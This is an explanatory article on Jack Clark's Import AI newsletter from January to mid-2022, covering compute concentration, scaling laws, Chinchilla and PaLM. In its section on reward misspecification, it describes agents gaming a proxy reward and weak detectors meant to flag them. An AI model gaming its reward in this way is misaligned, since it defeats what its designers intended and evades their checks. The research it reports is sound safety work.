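# Import AI, January to June 2022: Jack Clark's newsletter on Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato

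## The newsletter and its author at the start of 2022

Import AI is a newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes and publishes it about once a week. In a typical issue, Clark summarises five or six new papers, datasets, company announcements or government documents, explains why he thinks each one matters, and ends with a short science fiction story.

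Between January and May 2022 Clark published seventeen issues, numbers 279 to 295. ChatGPT was not released until that November, and few people outside the field had used a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can then write, translate and answer questions. But the laboratories were moving quickly, and in these months DeepMind published Chinchilla and Gato, Google published PaLM, and OpenAI unveiled the image generator DALL-E 2. Clark was writing at the time, with good access and a stake in the outcome.

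### From reporter to co-founder

Clark was a journalist before working in AI. On the newsletter's Substack page, Clark claims to have been "the world's only distributed systems reporter" at The Register, a technology news site, and then "the world's only neural network reporter" at Bloomberg. Distributed systems are programs that run across many computers at once, which is how companies train large AI models. After Bloomberg, Clark joined OpenAI, first in communications and later as policy director, and left to help found Anthropic. Anthropic began in 2021 and describes itself as an AI safety and research company.

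Clark held several posts besides the one at Anthropic in 2022. The OECD's *Jack Clark*, a speaker's biography for an event that year, lists Clark as policy director of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical survey of the field, and as co-chair of an OECD working group on how to define and classify AI systems. It also mentions a fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In April Clark also joined a US government advisory committee. So when Clark wrote about AI policy, Clark or close colleagues had often helped shape it.

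In March 2026, Clark became Anthropic's head of public benefit and took charge of a new unit that studies the risks of AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026).

### Readers and purpose

*Jack Clark*, an older profile also from the OECD, dates from Clark's time at OpenAI and describes the newsletter's readers as "more than ten thousand experts". By the 2022 event, the figure was more than 25,000 people. Clark gives 70,000 in *About*, a biography on the newsletter's site from 2024 or later. These numbers probably all come from Clark, but the growth is believable.

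The writing suggests that Clark had researchers, policymakers and newcomers to AI in mind. Clark seldom explained benchmarks or training methods, and in issue 290 asked readers to email papers on real-world uses of symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules and logic. In issue 286, Clark described the software Microsoft uses to run its data centres as one enormous computer, and wrote that it "should make policymakers pay attention". In issue 282, Clark recommended an internship at the AI company Hugging Face partly because it required no programming.

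Clark's fullest statement of purpose is on the Substack page, but it was written later and should be applied to 2022 with some care. It describes making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people as the greatest challenge of the century. Clark reasons that only a few people understand what is happening in AI, and that if the gap between them and everyone else closes, societies will "naturally" build whatever they need to stay stable. That last claim is a large one, and Clark offers no argument for it. Clark was already promoting legibility in 2022, however. Clark recommended an internship writing model cards, short documents that set out what a model is for and what data went into it, and praised them as one of the best ways to increase the "legibility" of AI models. In issue 283 Clark also welcomed a project on tools for auditing AI, commenting that measuring an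 ungoverned space is one way to govern it.

### What an issue contains

Issue 285 of Import AI is a good specimen. It has five news items, on these subjects:

- the language-model company Cohere, which had raised $125 million;
- a paper from Berkeley on public policy for reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by trial and reward;
- Wukong, a Chinese dataset of 100 million images with captions;
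- a DeepMind system that controls the plasma in a fusion reactor;
- a plea for European chip-making from ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the makers of advanced chips depend on.

The fusion item shows how Clark structures his items. A teaser between dots ("The era of the centaur scientist cometh") follows the headline, and then Clark describes the work. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in a simulator of a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. They then moved the controller to a real tokamak without further tuning, where it adjusted the magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It could also hold two separate droplets of plasma in one vessel. Clark compares the job to that of an octopus shaping a tube of clay that spins too fast to follow. He then reflects that, after years of flashy results in video games, reinforcement learning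 was now being used in the physical world. In the paragraph headed "Why this matters", he extends the point to science in general, where he expects people and machines to work as a pair. The item ends with a link to the paper in *Nature*.

The headings help readers check Clark's judgement because they mostly separate the summary of a paper from his opinion of it. His opinion and most of his predictions appear under "Why this matters". Some items use the heading "What this means" instead, and a few short ones include no opinion.

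The AI Ethics Brief, a guest column by Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, follows the news in issue 285. That week Gupta covered a study in which MIT researchers visited 44 manufacturers in the United States and 11 in Germany to find out why factories have fewer robots than one would expect. Robots are expensive to install and poorly suited to small runs of many different products. The column is drier than the rest of the newsletter and has its own "Why it matters". In issue 287 Clark interrupted Gupta's text to refuse to call Facebook by its new name, Meta, which is why "Facebook" appears throughout that spring's issues. Issues 279, 286, 289, 293 and 294 did not include the column.

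Each issue ends with a story, usually under the heading Tech Tales. The story in issue 285, "The Day the Patents Activated", is set in 2028. Google begins to enforce its patents on the basic techniques of AI, and programmers respond by using AI to alter their algorithms until no patent clearly covers them. After the story, Clark lists what inspired it, which in this case includes a real Google patent. The stories often take up that week's news, and Clark expresses his worries in them with fewer qualifications than in the items.

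### A promise and a publication record

The year's first issue, *Import AI 279*, came out on 10 January. In it, Clark (2022) told readers that the newsletter was "going to get weirder, more specific, and hopefully more valuable", and promised more work on a collection of its short stories. The issue was otherwise ordinary, with five items, four of them with a "Why this matters", and a story about a hit video game whose best players are directing real soldiers without knowing it. Whether the newsletter then became weirder is a matter of taste, but its layout hardly changed, and issue 295 has the same parts in the same order as issue 285.

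The newsletter came out almost weekly until May. Clark (2022) wrote *Import AI 282* on 1 February, three issues and about three weeks after the first of the year, and issue 295 followed in the second half of May. June seems to have had no issue, and Clark gave no reason for the gap. *Import AI 296* (Clark, 2022) is dated 11 July and covers No Language Left Behind, a family of models that translate between 200 languages, which Meta had announced that month. Clark opened the issue with a complaint about a chatbot that imitated a dead Supreme Court justice.

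### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Much of what Clark wrote about in these months involves how large a model is and what it takes to train one. Three quantities describe most of this.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its **parameters** are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and training changes them little by little to reduce the network's errors. The networks in issue 279 range from 1.7 million parameters, for one that spots faults in solar panels, to 260 billion, for Baidu's language model ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The solar-panel network beat a general-purpose network with 138 million parameters.

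A **token** is a unit of data that a model reads or produces. In text, it is usually a short word or part of a longer one, and an English token averages about three quarters of a word.

**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For a large language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

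GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, was the model against which Clark and nearly everyone else measured new ones. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The estimate is then

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Figures from later in the year give a sense of how large that number is. In *Import AI 299*, Clark quoted the chip-maker NVIDIA as saying that 1,024 of its A100 chips could now train a model of 175 billion parameters in 24 days. A single chip would need about 590,000 hours, or 67 years. If NVIDIA assumed the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3, each chip would have to perform some 150 trillion useful operations a second. That is about half of an A100's theoretical maximum, so the estimate is roughly consistent with what the hardware can do.

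The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing the tokens in a passage with one another. It also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. But mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so the Chinese models with more than a trillion parameters that Clark covered in March needed far less compute than the formula would give for their size.

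The formula gives the compute needed to train a model, but not how good the model will be. A model with half the parameters and twice the tokens takes the same compute to train. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and at the start of 2022 most laboratories with more compute were still using it to train larger models. With Chinchilla, DeepMind examined whether that was the best use of the compute.

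### Clark as an interested party

Clark was helping to run a company in the industry the newsletter covered, and was inconsistent about disclosing this to readers. Clark readily disclosed personal ties. When former Google, DeepMind and OpenAI researchers founded a company named Adept, Clark included a "Bias alert" in issue 293 saying that one of the founders, David Luan, was a former colleague from OpenAI and "a nice chap". In issue 288, Clark recommended the new AI Index report and mentioned co-chairing the project. Clark also told readers in issue 292, on joining the government committee, that the "dayjob at Anthropic" would continue.

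Clark said less about his employer when it was part of the story. In issue 286 he reported the founding of Aligned AI, a safety company from Oxford, and listed Anthropic among the other new companies in the field without mentioning his own role there. The same issue opens with an essay by "my colleague, Amanda Askell", with a teaser about views from inside a lab that Clark did not name. In issue 291 he again left out his role when he named Anthropic as an example of the new safety companies, in an item on another of them, Conjecture.

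These are single words in lists, and many subscribers must have known where Clark worked. The argument around the second case still deserves a closer look. Clark reasoned that if AI were at the start of a real take-off, many companies would suddenly appear that were trying to build more capable systems and make them safe, and that "exactly" this had happened. But people, Clark among them, start such companies because they already believe a take-off is near, so the number of companies is evidence of that belief and only weak evidence of the take-off itself.

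It is harder to say which way this interest biased the coverage. Anthropic had nothing to sell in early 2022 and, by its own account, took two years to release its first commercial model. Cohere and Adept, which Clark covered in a fairly friendly tone, were future competitors more than present ones. Clark also complained repeatedly that a few private companies controlled the largest computers, which would be an odd complaint from a co-founder trying to promote a private AI company. Clark's outlook is a more likely source of bias, since Clark had built a career on the belief that AI would soon become very powerful. That belief probably influenced both the choice of papers and the verdicts on them.

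Clark has kept this double role. In *Import AI 482*, the newest issue in late November 2026, he was still explaining "why this matters" and closing with a story. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, puts the newsletter's audience at more than 100,000 people a week.

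## January to early April: who controls the computers that train large models

Clark complained in the newsletter all winter about who owned the largest computers. He made the argument in pieces, in the "Why this matters" paragraphs of items on a supercomputer, a scheduling program and a Chinese training run.

### From chips to political power

In issue 282 of Import AI, Clark covered Facebook's new AI Research SuperCluster, which had 6,080 NVIDIA A100 chips. Facebook planned to expand it to 16,000. NVIDIA later said that training a model the size of GPT-3 took about 590,000 chip-hours. If the work divided perfectly among the chips, the first version could train such a model in about four days and the full machine in about a day and a half. Clark compared it with Perlmutter, a US government machine and the world's fifth-largest supercomputer, which had about 6,000 A100s.

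Clark reasoned that companies now had as much computing power as nation states, which had caused "a dilution of political power from the commons" and a gain for private firms. He thought that once companies had far more than states, they would pull further ahead, because computation lets its owner "run experiments to see the future faster than your competitor". They would then keep taking over important functions of government.

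The chip count supports the first step, at least for AI work. Clark did not supply the argument that the later steps need. Facebook may have been able to run more AI experiments than the US government, but a government can tax or regulate a data centre, or cut off its supply of chips, without owning a computer.

The example in issue 286 was Singularity, the Microsoft software that Clark described as one enormous computer. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheduler, a program that decides which job runs on which chips. Ordinarily a training job is tied to the chips it started on, and after a failure it has to go back to its last saved state, if it has one. Singularity places a second program between the job and the chips to intercept every instruction that passes between them. This lets the scheduler freeze a job, copy its exact state and restart it on other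 chips, even in another part of the world. The scheduler can also move a job onto fewer chips when a more urgent one arrives. In Microsoft's tests, the system slowed jobs by at most 3%.

Microsoft designed Singularity for "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the type of chip used for most AI training. Clark asked what would happen when only private companies "unaffiliated with any single nation state" could use computing on that scale. This is a good question, but Singularity doesn't fit it well. Shukla and colleagues give lower cost as their one key goal, and their software shares chips among many separate jobs. They also describe pricing tiers. In their illustrative figures, a job that needs 100 hours on dedicated chips would take at most 105 hours in the premium tier and 143 in the standard one. This looks like a service for paying customers, who could use the computer but not control it.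 Microsoft is also an American company subject to American law, so "unaffiliated" doesn't describe it well.

In issue 287 Clark reported that Graphcore, a chip designer, planned a machine with twice the AI performance of Facebook's for about $120 million. Many governments could afford that, so money was not obviously what held them back. In issue 288 he argued that much of the knowledge needed to train a large model was unpublished, and that a few companies employed most of the people who had it. He called this dangerous because these companies had little incentive to put national security before profit, and because universities would matter less at the frontier the longer it lasted. The point about expertise is probably the soundest part of his argument, since a government can buy chips within a year or two but would find it much harder to hire a team that has already trained a large model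 and seen how training fails.

### China as the alternative

Clark's example of a better arrangement, also in issue 288, was BaGuaLu, a system for training very large models on a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese processors. Its developers came from Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute. Clark wrote that such joint projects between government, universities and companies "basically never" happened in the United States.

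The team trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters and showed that the system could scale to 14.5 trillion and then 174 trillion. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) compares the last figure to the number of synapses in a human brain. Showing that a system can run a model of a given size is very different from training that model until it is useful. Clark made this distinction, but GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, did not when it wrote that BAAI had "released" a BaGuaLu model with 14.5 trillion parameters. These were also mixture-of-experts models, so their parameter counts overstate their effective size relative to GPT-3.

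Clark's picture of China was too simple even then. In January Clark had covered ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model from the private company Baidu, and used it to remind readers that models like GPT-3 were "a global phenomenon". A paper Clark co-wrote in February lists two more Chinese models on the scale of GPT-3, from the companies Huawei and Inspur. The list leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which were BAAI's strength.

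Clark conceded one exception in the West. In January, Hugging Face and a large group of academics in the BigScience project were trying to train a language model with 104 billion parameters on a French public supercomputer, and had published notes on the difficulties. Clark called the project "the exception that proves the rule". That July BigScience released BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, trained on the same public machine. It was about the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had built two years earlier.

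In *Import AI 290*, Clark returned to the subject of China with a long survey of large models. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) has about a hundred authors, many of them at BAAI and Tsinghua. Clark found the contents unremarkable and read the paper as a "statement of intent" from people who had already built models with more than a trillion parameters. He also drew attention to the authors based at Microsoft, New York University and the Canadian institute Mila, and wrote that an asterisk on their names marked the work as produced by BAAI. He misread the asterisks. The one on the paper's title leads to the BAAI label, while those on the names mean that the authors contributed equally, and the author from New York University has none. BAAI did produce the survey, but the asterisks don't show whom the authors abroad were working for.

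*A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research* (Carlini, 2022) showed on 8 April that the survey contained passages copied from at least a dozen earlier papers. One of these was Carlini's own paper on removing duplicate text from training data, and Carlini used the software from that paper to find the other copies. A few days later Carlini asked readers not to start a witch hunt, adding that roughly 1% of published papers contain a larger share of copied text. The copying damages the survey as scholarship but hardly affects Clark's reading of it, which depended on who had signed the survey.

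Clark predicted that if these researchers went on to build large models, the models would spread "much more evenly throughout China's AI ecosystem" than the closed models of Western companies did. Yuan and colleagues describe a less equal arrangement. They compare large models to an electricity supply, with the models producing "intelligence", and expect small businesses to use them through an interface. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 in this way.

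In 2026, companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot lead Chinese AI, and BAAI is not among the leaders. Some of the people Clark was watching did build large models, but at companies. Jie Tang, who designed the roadmap, helped found Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. These companies have published the weights of many of their models, so Chinese models have spread widely, both inside and outside China. Clark was right that they would spread, but he wrongly expected this to happen through a state-backed institute and its ties to universities and government.

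### Predictable error, unpredictable abilities

Clark's proposals for the West are in the February paper, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. All thirty authors worked at Anthropic, and Clark is the last of them. They start from scaling laws. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over a wide range of text. As training compute C grows, the loss L falls roughly as a power law:

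L ≈ a × C^(−b)

Here a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to earlier training runs. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction, 10^(−b), provided that the model and its training data grow in the right proportion. A laboratory can therefore train a few small models, fit a straight line to their losses on logarithmic axes, and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. According to Ganguli and colleagues, this predictability makes investing in large models much less risky and explains why so many companies were building them.

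A model's specific abilities are much harder to predict than its overall performance. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. On a broad test of knowledge where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

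Part of the jump in arithmetic may come from the scoring, since a sum counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently. Per-digit accuracies of 20%, 43% and 93% would then give whole-sum accuracies of 0.8%, 8% and 80%, so the improvement looks much less sudden when measured per digit. But people who use the model need the whole sum to be right, and they can't tell from the smooth loss curve when the model will start getting it right.

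Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether a harmful ability could appear without anyone intending it. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would reoffend, though they think nobody should use such models for this task. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial program built for this purpose. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

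The paper argued that people outside the companies should be able to look for such things. The largest language models that anyone could freely download had between 6 and 20 billion parameters, and the academic share of the most compute-hungry research had been falling for years. The paper's first request was therefore for national research clouds that academics could use cheaply or for free. It noted that training a model like GPT-3 cost between one and ten million dollars, while the Large Hadron Collider had cost $5 billion to build. It acknowledged that giving more groups large computers could add to the risks, but argued that the increase would be small because academics have little reason to deploy models commercially.

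They also asked for:

- more "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its faults before release;
- experiments with outside oversight of AI companies, and regulation that turns good voluntary practice into law;
- better tools for evaluating models;
- research into why some abilities appear suddenly.

Most of these requests would have put little burden on Anthropic, and a university cluster did not threaten its business, but that does not make the requests wrong.

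### When the reward is wrong

Issue 280 had already covered a similar surprise in much smaller systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and then scored them on the true reward. They devised nine proxies across four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid.

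In one traffic task, the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed as a proxy. Small networks learned to merge a self-driving car smoothly onto a highway. Networks above a certain size learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed because cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car never completed its commute. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of behaviour a phase transition, and found one for four of the nine proxies. In most of the environments, the proxy was strongly correlated with the true reward, but the agents still exploited the difference.

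Clark overstated the problem when he reported that it appeared "in all cases". The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. It did not fall for either of the two Riverraid proxies as the networks grew, because larger agents flew better and scored more points. Longer training on one of those two proxies eventually did harm, however.

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect the bad agents automatically. Their detectors compare an agent's choices with those of a trusted, usually smaller agent, and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, though Clark gave the range as 45% to 81% and called the measure accuracy. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and each task had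 only 10 to 23 agents to judge, so even the high scores are uncertain. Clark rightly concluded that the method was not good enough to rely on.

Both papers give a reason to widen access to large models, since researchers without it will not see faults that appear only above a certain size. But Pan and colleagues worked at Caltech and Berkeley, and their networks were tiny compared with any large language model, so universities could evidently still do important safety research without a supercomputer.

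### How the argument has held up

Spending has since moved further in the direction Clark described than the 2022 figures would suggest. The comparison with the Large Hadron Collider no longer works, because the biggest technology companies each spend more than the collider's $5 billion on data centres and other equipment in a single quarter. The United States began a pilot of a national research cloud in 2024, but on a far smaller scale, and companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft donated some of the computing time.

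China has not become the public counterweight that Clark described, because the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese laboratories have had to work with fewer and weaker chips. This counts against the argument in issue 282, since companies own most of the computers but a state has had a large say in who may buy the chips.

In issue 286, a few items after the one on Singularity, Clark also wrote that AI had "shifted into a multi-polar era" because so many new companies were joining in. This is compatible with his concern about concentration if he meant that power was moving from the public sector to the private one. It is harder to reconcile with a fear that a handful of firms would control everything, which his phrase "a tiny number of private companies" suggests he also had.

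The spread of open weights is the best argument against Clark. It had already begun that February, when the volunteer group EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. Clark noted in the same issue that within about two weeks a start-up called ForeFront was selling a service that let customers adapt it. Facebook followed with OPT in May. By 2026 the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. A university can download one, examine its internals and test it for the faults that Ganguli and colleagues worried about, mostly without needing a national research cloud.

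Open weights do less to solve the problem of control. A university that downloads a model still cannot train the next one or decide what goes into it. The university also depends on companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to give their models away, and they could stop whenever that no longer suits them.

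## April: Chinchilla and PaLM

On 29 March 2022, DeepMind published a paper on a model named Chinchilla, with evidence that the whole field, including DeepMind, had been training models that were too big for the computing power available. Clark covered the paper in issue 290 on 5 April. Google announced PaLM, which was bigger than those earlier models, on 4 April, and Clark covered it in issue 291 on 11 April.

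### The advice of 2020

A laboratory usually knows its training compute in advance, from the number of chips it has and the weeks it can use them. It can use that compute to train a large model on few tokens or a smaller one on many. The standard guide to this choice was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the best number of parameters N grows with training compute C as C^0.73, while the number of tokens D grows as about C^0.27. By this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and train it on about 1.9 times as many tokens.

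This was because large models learn more from each token, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving. Kaplan and colleagues wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." Developers followed this advice, and Gopher, DeepMind's own 2021 model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

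Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a problem in their own results. A separate fit, for how much data a model needs to avoid simply memorising it, implied that tokens should grow as about C^0.54. The two formulas conflicted at very roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and the researchers concluded that their scaling laws must break down by that scale.

### Four hundred training runs

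Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, returned to the question with more than 400 training runs. Their models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and read between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and picked out the run with the lowest loss at every level of compute. The best N and the best D both grew as C^0.50.
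2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. On a graph of loss against size, every budget produced a valley with the best model at the bottom. N grew as C^0.49 and D as C^0.51.
3. They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs. N grew as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54.

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

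Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to read fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. Solving this gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so parameters and training tokens should grow in proportion. Doubling both takes four times the compute. In practice the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

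Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement with the 2020 paper to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, about 130 billion tokens long, and took the results of shorter runs from partway through, when the learning rate was still too high. This made short runs look worse than they should have. The effect would have mattered most at small budgets, where it made small models with long runs look best, and so exaggerated how fast models should grow as budgets increased. Later researchers found that Kaplan and colleagues had also contributed to the disagreement by leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary when counting parameters, which make up a large share of a small model. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) discuss this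 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods pointed to a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and took about the same compute to train.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chinchilla | Gopher |
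|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied and mostly difficult tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension for older pupils | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions | Facts from memory, with 64 examples | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common mistakes, no examples | 43.6% | 29.5% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 80.8% | 79.2% |

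Seventy-three forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. It did worse than Gopher in only four of the benchmark's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than model size and the amount of training data. For Chinchilla, DeepMind also changed the algorithm that updates the parameters, kept a more precise copy of them, and altered how it split text into tokens. In DeepMind's tests on a small model, the first two changes lowered the loss on their own, so some of Chinchilla's advantage came from them. Chinchilla's training data was also more likely to include test material, because there was more than four times as much of it. And DeepMind had only two runs at this scale to compare. Still, these problems are unlikely to account for all of a ten-point gain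 on BIG-bench by a model that needs about a quarter as much compute to run.

### A faulty fit and a sound result

The third method turned out to contain a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the published formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, when DeepMind had used 20. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a graph in the paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their new fit was

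L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The same fault had produced margins of error so narrow that, by the estimate of Besiroglu and colleagues, they would have needed 600,000 training runs.

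Under the corrected formula, limited size adds about 0.05 to Gopher's loss and limited data adds about 0.13. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08. Chinchilla's smaller size therefore raised its loss by about 0.03 relative to Gopher's, but its additional training data lowered it by nearly twice as much.

Schaeffer and colleagues then found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper were ambiguous, differing by up to 15.2% depending on the method of counting. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter with every count. Researchers are still improving the Chinchilla formula. An alternative in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of its error when predicting larger models in one dataset, although the two had almost equal error on the most distant predictions.

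### Clark's item and his prediction

Clark's short item on Chinchilla is third in issue 290. He gives the sizes and token counts of Chinchilla and Gopher, notes that they used equal compute, and includes a quotation on the need for good data. He leaves out the paper's three methods, its formula, its rule that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and all the scores. A reader would learn that more data helps, but not how much data a model of a given size should have.

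It also leaves out Kaplan and colleagues, so it doesn't mention that DeepMind had overturned their advice, which was then standard. Jared Kaplan and three of his nine co-authors, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had since founded Anthropic with Clark. Clark probably left the reversal out for lack of space, but it was the most newsworthy part of the Chinchilla paper.

Clark predicted that the finding would "change how most developers of large-scale models approach training". He was right, though developers soon went well past DeepMind's ratio of training data to model size because small models cost less to use, which Clark had called "another nice bonus". DeepMind's calculation gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't include what the company pays for every token the model processes after release.

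According to the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size can match its loss if trained on about 2.6 times as many tokens, or 104 per parameter. This takes 30% more training compute, but the smaller model uses half as much compute to process each token, so the savings offset the extra training once users have put about 2.5 trillion tokens through it. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) analyzed this trade-off in general and advised anyone expecting around a billion requests to train a smaller model for longer. They also trained 47 models to check, and found that quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though more slowly than a formula fitted at ordinary ratios would predict.

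Some developers have since trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. In 2025 Alibaba used about 36 trillion for Qwen3, which is over 1,100 per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter version. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as "deliberately overtrained" and keeps the figure of 20 only for the case DeepMind studied. For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio also depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 22 per parameter if all are counted, but 400 if only those used for a given token are. The companies with the strongest closed models don't publish their token counts, so outsiders can't tell what ratio they use.

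### PaLM and the data it lacked

PaLM had 540 billion parameters, and Clark's teaser for it was "The scaling will continue until we run out of TPUs", Google's own AI chips. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported in Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, that training used 6,144 TPU v4 chips, while Gopher had used 4,096 of an older type. The chips ran at 57.8% of their theoretical maximum speed, a record for a language model of this size. The higher this percentage, the more training a laboratory gets from the same chips.

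PaLM beat earlier large models, including Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 common English tests. On 58 tasks from BIG-bench, it did better than the average person when given five examples of each. Its average score rose by a similar amount each time Google multiplied the model's size, and Narang and Chowdhery took this as a sign that the gains from scale had not levelled off. The trend is based on only three sizes of PaLM.

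Clark wrote in *Import AI 291* that, given DeepMind's result, a model like PaLM could be "even more powerful if it was trained on substantially more data". Google had trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, only about 1.4 per parameter. Clark was right, but to reach Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter with a model of the same size, Google would have needed 10.8 trillion tokens and nearly 14 times the compute.

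The cheaper lesson was to make the model smaller. PaLM's training took about

6 × (540 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

At 20 tokens per parameter, PaLM's training compute would suit a model of roughly 145 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, PaLM's penalties for size and data add up to about 0.13, and the smaller model's to about 0.12. The difference before rounding is 0.012, around half of what DeepMind gained by going from Gopher to Chinchilla. PaLM's size and data were better balanced than Gopher's, so Google lost less quality than the ratio of 1.4 tokens per parameter suggests. It lost more in running costs, since the smaller model would have needed about a quarter of the computation per token.

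The Chinchilla paper came out six days before Google announced PaLM, so Google could hardly have acted on it. PaLM beat Chinchilla despite a poor balance between model size and training data, because it used more than four times the training compute.

### Showing the work

Many of PaLM's best results on reasoning depended on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took the usual prompt, which contains a few sample questions with only their answers, and added the intermediate steps to each sample without changing the model.

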